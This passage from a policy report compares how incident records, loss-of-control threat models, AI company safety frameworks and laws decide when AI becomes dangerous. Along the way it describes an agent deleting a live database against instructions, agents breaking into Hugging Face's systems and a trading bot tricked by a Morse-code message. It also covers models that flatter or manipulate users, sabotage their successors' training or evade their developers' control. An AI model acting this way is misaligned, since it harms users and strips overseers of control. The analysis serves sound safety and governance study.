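The matched cases also don't represent the full collection, because scammers and private companies such as OpenAI did not file reports with the financial regulator. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, while failures of AI systems account for 13% of all incidents and 30% of the matched ones. The share of harm that arises in a system's own output is therefore probably well below 58% in the full collection.

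A separate label in their data is more relevant to the question of access. It records whether a person reviewed the system's act before it took effect, watched and could have intervened, or only used the system as a tool. The paper's main results don't use this label. Under the labelling rules, the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop, so a chatbot message that upsets its reader counts as an act that nobody reviewed.

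That makes sense when the message itself is the harm, as it was for the student. But if a reader hurts themselves weeks later, the final act is the reader's under the last-step test. Counting by the researchers' rule would give many more harms without a human check, but only because the rule treats displaying text as an act, as the widest reading of "actuator" does.

### What the counts leave out

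A harm enters these catalogues only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and reports it, and usually only if a journalist writes about it. Mengesha and colleagues think a fatal robotaxi crash is very likely to be recorded, but harm from a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes probably won't be. The catalogues therefore favour sudden, visible events and may overstate the share of harm that comes from physical machines.

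The AI Incident Database gives almost no indication of how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching entries for 2025. From OpenAI's published figures, they estimate that chatbots responded in one of these ways in about 4 million conversations that year with Americans who had sought support. The estimate assumes that other chatbots respond much as ChatGPT does, and most of those conversations presumably didn't lead to an injury.

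The number of incidents can also rise while a technology becomes safer. American companies reported 537 crashes involving automated driving systems to the regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5.

Nobody has similar estimates of use for AI as a whole, and without them the records can't show whether direct access makes a system more dangerous. Suppose systems with direct access account for 20% of incidents. If they account for 5% of all AI use, each use is nearly five times as likely to lead to an incident as a use of other systems, but if they account for half of all use, each use is only a quarter as likely to.

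Simple counts also don't measure severity. The missile strike on the school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, and an FBI promotional video that reportedly used AI-recreated clips from a Beastie Boys music video each count as one incident. The strike was the deadliest event in the May to July batch, but it isn't among the 29 physical and agent cases because Atherton filed it under public-sector decisions. The public evidence indicates that people took the last step in the strike. The MIT tracker does rate severity, but its ratings can be only as good as the reports the language model reads.

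### Whether misuse should count

A defender of the access claim could reply that most of these cases involve people misusing a tool. A criminal who makes a fake video is dangerous with or without AI, and people don't blame the telephone for telephone fraud. On this view, the records show that people are dangerous, and AI itself becomes dangerous only when it acts.

Removing the misuse cases changes the proportions, but not enough to support the reply. Scams, political fakes and sexual images are mostly deliberate, and account for 64 of the 148 incidents from May to July. The 12 privacy and reputation cases are a mix of deliberate and unintended harm. Without either group, 72 incidents remain, of which 29 are in the physical and agent groups. That doubles their share to 40%, but the other 60% still consists mainly of cases such as invented legal citations, false facial-recognition matches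 and harmful conversations with chatbots. Most of the people involved in those cases weren't trying to hurt anyone.

Excluding misuse would also remove some of the best examples of direct access. In May 2026, someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. In July, an attacker's ransomware operation, reportedly driven by a language model, targeted a company's live database. Anyone who excludes deepfake scams because a human was the culprit would have to exclude these cases too, even though these systems could move money or attack a database themselves.

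People who give this reply also concede that someone can do serious harm with an AI system that has no direct access. Restricting what AI systems can connect to would not have stopped the fake videos of Martin Lewis, because the software that made them didn't need access to anyone's bank account.

The reply is stronger as a doubt about how much AI adds. Criminals impersonated celebrities long before deepfakes, and some of the victims might have lost their money to a cruder scam. The database's editors ask whether the same harm would have happened in much the same way without AI. A deepfake scam can easily pass that test because the method would have been different, even if the criminal would otherwise have stolen as much by telephone. Measuring what AI added would require comparing what similar criminals stole with and without it, which a list of incidents doesn't show.

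## How threat models, company frameworks and laws draw the line

Incident records count harm after it has happened. Companies and governments that want to prevent harm have to decide beforehand which AI systems need special care. They use four kinds of trigger:

- An output trigger applies when a system produces a certain kind of content, such as encouragement to self-harm.
- A capability trigger applies when a system is able to do something dangerous, even if nobody has used it that way.
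- An access trigger applies when a system can reach something important, such as a bank account or a power station.
- A deployment trigger applies when people use a system for a certain purpose or in a certain setting, such as choosing military targets.

Few of the main rules in force in late 2026 rely on the access trigger alone, though it would be enough if AI were dangerous only once it could act directly.

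### Access as the easiest thing to change

The threat model that focuses most on access is *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They reviewed 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and found 12 concrete enough to plot by severity and by how hard the harm would be to stop. Eight would do great damage that people could eventually contain, and four would do permanent harm, such as extinction. Stix and colleagues use "deviation" for less serious failures that do limited harm and are easy to contain, such as an agent deleting a company's database.

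The obvious way to prevent loss of control would be to list the abilities that make it possible and watch for them. Stix and colleagues set this aside for now, because researchers don't agree on which abilities matter, how much of each is too much, or how several moderate abilities might combine. They concentrate on three things outside the model:

- Deployment context is the use of a system together with its setting. Transcribing old documents for an army is a different context from helping it to choose targets.
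- Affordances are a system's means of affecting the world, such as sending email or opening cloud computing accounts.
- Permissions are what the system may do with its affordances. It might be able to reach a social media site, for example, but have permission only to read posts.

Before granting an affordance, people should consider whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible. They should then use permissions to block anything the task doesn't need. This is the principle of least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend. Stix and colleagues would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

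The PocketOS deletion shows why it helps to list every action. A list of what Crane's token allowed would have included deleting the company's data.

Stix and colleagues recommend limiting access because such limits are feasible today, which is a good reason even if danger begins earlier. They warn that a more capable system might persuade badly informed users to give it more affordances, and that this could begin in a chat window. They also expect commercial pressure against the limits, because each limit makes a system less useful.

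A test based on deployment context also covers some systems with few affordances. Maven, the targeting software used in Iran, reportedly only recommended the school in Minab as a target. A review of its affordances might have raised few concerns, but Stix and colleagues would treat any system used for targeting as high-stakes.

### Influence without a body

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, combine capability and access with several other factors in a model of what they call effective power:

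effective power = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

Here *c* is the system's cognitive capability, *a* is its autonomy, and *r* is the resources it can use, such as money, data and tools. The term *d* is the authority people have delegated to it, and *k* is how closely its actions are connected with those of people and other systems. Finally, *η* stands for its surroundings, including institutions and safeguards.

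Nobody can calculate effective power from this, because Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify *F*. They don't assume that every factor must be present or that more of one always means more danger. Better coordination, for example, could strengthen oversight. The model therefore makes no predictions, but it can serve as a checklist. A chatbot that thousands of officials consult has little autonomy and no formal authority, yet it could influence many decisions through the officials' authority.

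They all answer the objection that "AI has no body" by pointing out that a robot body is only one channel of influence. Others include software, communication networks, organisations and people who act on a system's output. They also caution that experiments in which language models use tools show only that the models can do so under the conditions tested, not that they can run critical infrastructure reliably. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe also has to explain how the harm would spread, why safeguards would fail and why people couldn't recover.

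This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a system without a body can't do harm, though it is weaker against Lee, who accepts that AI can influence people and operate software but doubts that it could survive without human workers.

Sienicki and Sienicki also qualify the idea that people can always switch an AI off. Switching off a model doesn't undo what people and other software have already done with its output. An organisation may also have the legal right to switch a system off but no other way to keep an essential service running.

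### Losing control without a decisive act

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and those that hand over less of it lose out to competitors. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to keep it in others. For example, a company that needs few workers can still spend its profits on lobbying.

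Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough precedent. Their governments rely less on taxpayers and have often given citizens less say.

People can hand over control to AI without any single step looking dangerous. If an organisation gives AI a tenth of the decisions people still make each year, people will make about 35% of all decisions after ten years and about 12% after twenty. Somebody will have approved each transfer, and some of the systems may only give advice that people have stopped questioning. The claim that AI becomes dangerous when it gains direct access to the world is hard to apply here, because no particular step gives it that access.

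The main objection is that work isn't people's only source of influence. Pensioners don't work, but they vote and own property. If AI systems reliably follow instructions, people could also use them to notice their own loss of influence and organise against it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating to AI systems doesn't disempower people as long as they can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement.

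A defender of the theory could reply that pensioners' rights are secure in countries whose governments still depend on other people's work. No country has ever run without human labour, so history can't show whether those rights would survive without it. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. The objection gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it doesn't show that the danger would begin when AI gains direct access to the world.

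### What the companies measure

The leading AI companies mostly use triggers based on what a model can do. For its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then defines the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. The thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for hacking both depend on how much a model helps an attacker, compared with having no generative AI. A model that only answers questions could therefore cross the weapons threshold.

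One of Google's thresholds applies only once people have actually used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become much faster as a result. Access matters mainly after a model has crossed a threshold in AI research, when Google may limit its affordances as one safeguard.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also tracks capabilities, but some of them depend on access. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for hacking because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The model would still be at that level in a plain chat window, which is reasonable because connecting a finished model to tools takes far less work than training one.

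After its agents got into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI began to combine the two triggers. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring for training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools after deciding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, a good reason not to apply it to everything. OpenAI also plans to revise its framework to take more account of the environments its models operate in.

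Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still listed by Anthropic as current in December, sets "capability or usage" thresholds in four areas. The two for chemical and biological weapons depend on capability alone. The first covers models that could help people with basic scientific training, and the second covers those that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists. A third threshold, for automated research, is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

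The remaining threshold depends heavily on access. It covers systems that people "highly" rely on, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. A very capable model with no access to sensitive assets would not meet it. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

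The consequences of crossing a threshold are less certain than they used to be. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic once committed to pausing if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place. Its current policy separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's framework for a different weakness, its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

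### Three ways to treat manipulation

Google has a threshold for manipulation but calls it exploratory. It applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably result in severe harm. To test for this, Google DeepMind (2026) measures people's attitudes before and after a conversation, and what they do afterwards. It also measures how often models try to manipulate people and how well they succeed. Google recommends no more than moderately strict security for such models, partly because it expects this kind of harm to develop slowly enough for society to respond. That may be true of propaganda, but a gradual response by society would do little to help someone in despair who talks to a chatbot every night.

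OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. One critic, a policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks the company was researching for possible inclusion.

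A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* again covered harmful manipulation, alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

Anthropic's four areas do not include manipulation of the public. Under the policy, a model's tendency to manipulate users counts as evidence about whether it might sabotage something. Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

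These choices are easier to defend for catastrophe than for ordinary harm. The experiments on political persuasion found effects that mostly faded within months, which is weak evidence that persuasion could cause a disaster. But all three frameworks concern severe, large-scale harm, so a chatbot that contributed to one suicide wouldn't cross a threshold in any of them.

### What the laws cover

European law does cover manipulation. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can break this rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Neither ban requires a system to have access to anything beyond the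 person it is talking to.

It is less clear how the first ban would apply to the chatbots in the British persuasion experiments. They made many false claims, but nobody had told most of them to deceive, and changing someone's opinion about a policy may not count as significant harm.

The Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, an indirect measure of capability. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply and lists four risks they must assess: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies must also consider what tools a model can use and how much human oversight it has.

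The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this would include an agent that deletes a database against instructions. Stix and colleagues doubt that the definition is meant to be this broad, because the code is about risks large enough to affect the whole European market.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of the following:

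1. giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
3. evading the control of its developer or user

A text-only system can meet the first condition. The second is close to this report's definition of direct access, but without the human check. None of the three conditions covers persuasion. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would not count as a single incident, and the chatbot might not have met any of the conditions.

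SB 53 also excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. This resembles Noah Smith's argument that a chatbot only repeats what a determined search would find. The law leaves open whether information is still in much the same form after a model has picked out the few dangerous facts from thousands of harmless ones.

A second California law from 2025, SB 243, deals with harm to individuals. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are children that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue.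 The law excludes some bots, such as those used only for customer service, but people can come to rely on a general-purpose chatbot that they first used for homework.

A rule in Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) comes closest to the access claim. It requires whoever has deployed an AI that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy. The rule is modest, since it applies only after deployment, and most of the Act limits the government's power to restrict computing. The rule would also be hard to apply to an AI that only advised a power station's staff, even if they always followed its advice.

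| Source | What triggers concern | Can a text-only system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Access and deployment | Yes, in a high-stakes setting |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | A mixture, including capability and access | Yes |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Deployment throughout society | Yes |
| Google | Mostly capability | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability, sometimes assuming tools | Yes, for biology |
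| Anthropic, weapons | Capability | Yes |
| Anthropic, sabotage | Access, reliance and capability | Probably not |
| EU ban on manipulation | Output and its effects | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Capability, with access considered | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Capability, then type and scale of harm | Yes, for weapons |
| California SB 243 | Deployment and output | Yes |
| Montana | Access to critical infrastructure | No |

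### What each trigger misses

Rules triggered by an AI's output miss dangerous content that looks harmless. A job advertisement asking someone to post a parcel may be one part of a fraud, and the faulty delete command is dangerous only because of the folders on one person's computer. A true forecast can start a bank run. These rules work best when the words cause harm directly, as when a chatbot encourages a user to kill themselves.

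Capability triggers miss weak systems that control something important. An Atari with the nuclear launch codes wouldn't be flagged by any test that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run. Capability triggers also miss harmful behavior in models that aren't unusually capable. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 that was a problem because it flattered people, which didn't require a new level of ability.

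A rule triggered by an AI's direct access to the world would miss the scientist who already has a laboratory and needs only an answer, most of the scams in the incident records, and code that a programmer copies from a chat window and runs. It can also miss access that nobody knows about, such as the token at PocketOS. At the same time, it would cover many low-risk devices, such as thermostats.

Deployment triggers depend on people using a system where and how they said they would. Attackers don't disclose their purpose, and people can turn to a chatbot sold for office work for close companionship. Settings that seem separate can also be connected. The agent at PocketOS was working in a test environment, which most lists of high-stakes settings would leave out, when it deleted the live database.

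Combining triggers helps only if the rule specifies whether a system must meet all of them or just one. A rule that requires all of them misses any system that fails to meet one, so Anthropic's sabotage threshold would miss a powerful model without sensitive access and a weak model with plenty of it. A rule that requires only one has far fewer gaps but covers a lot of harmless software. OpenAI's monitoring rule shows how much this choice can affect cost. If checking adds 20% to the cost of whatever it covers, checking everything adds 20% to the total cost, while checking the riskiest tenth adds 2%.
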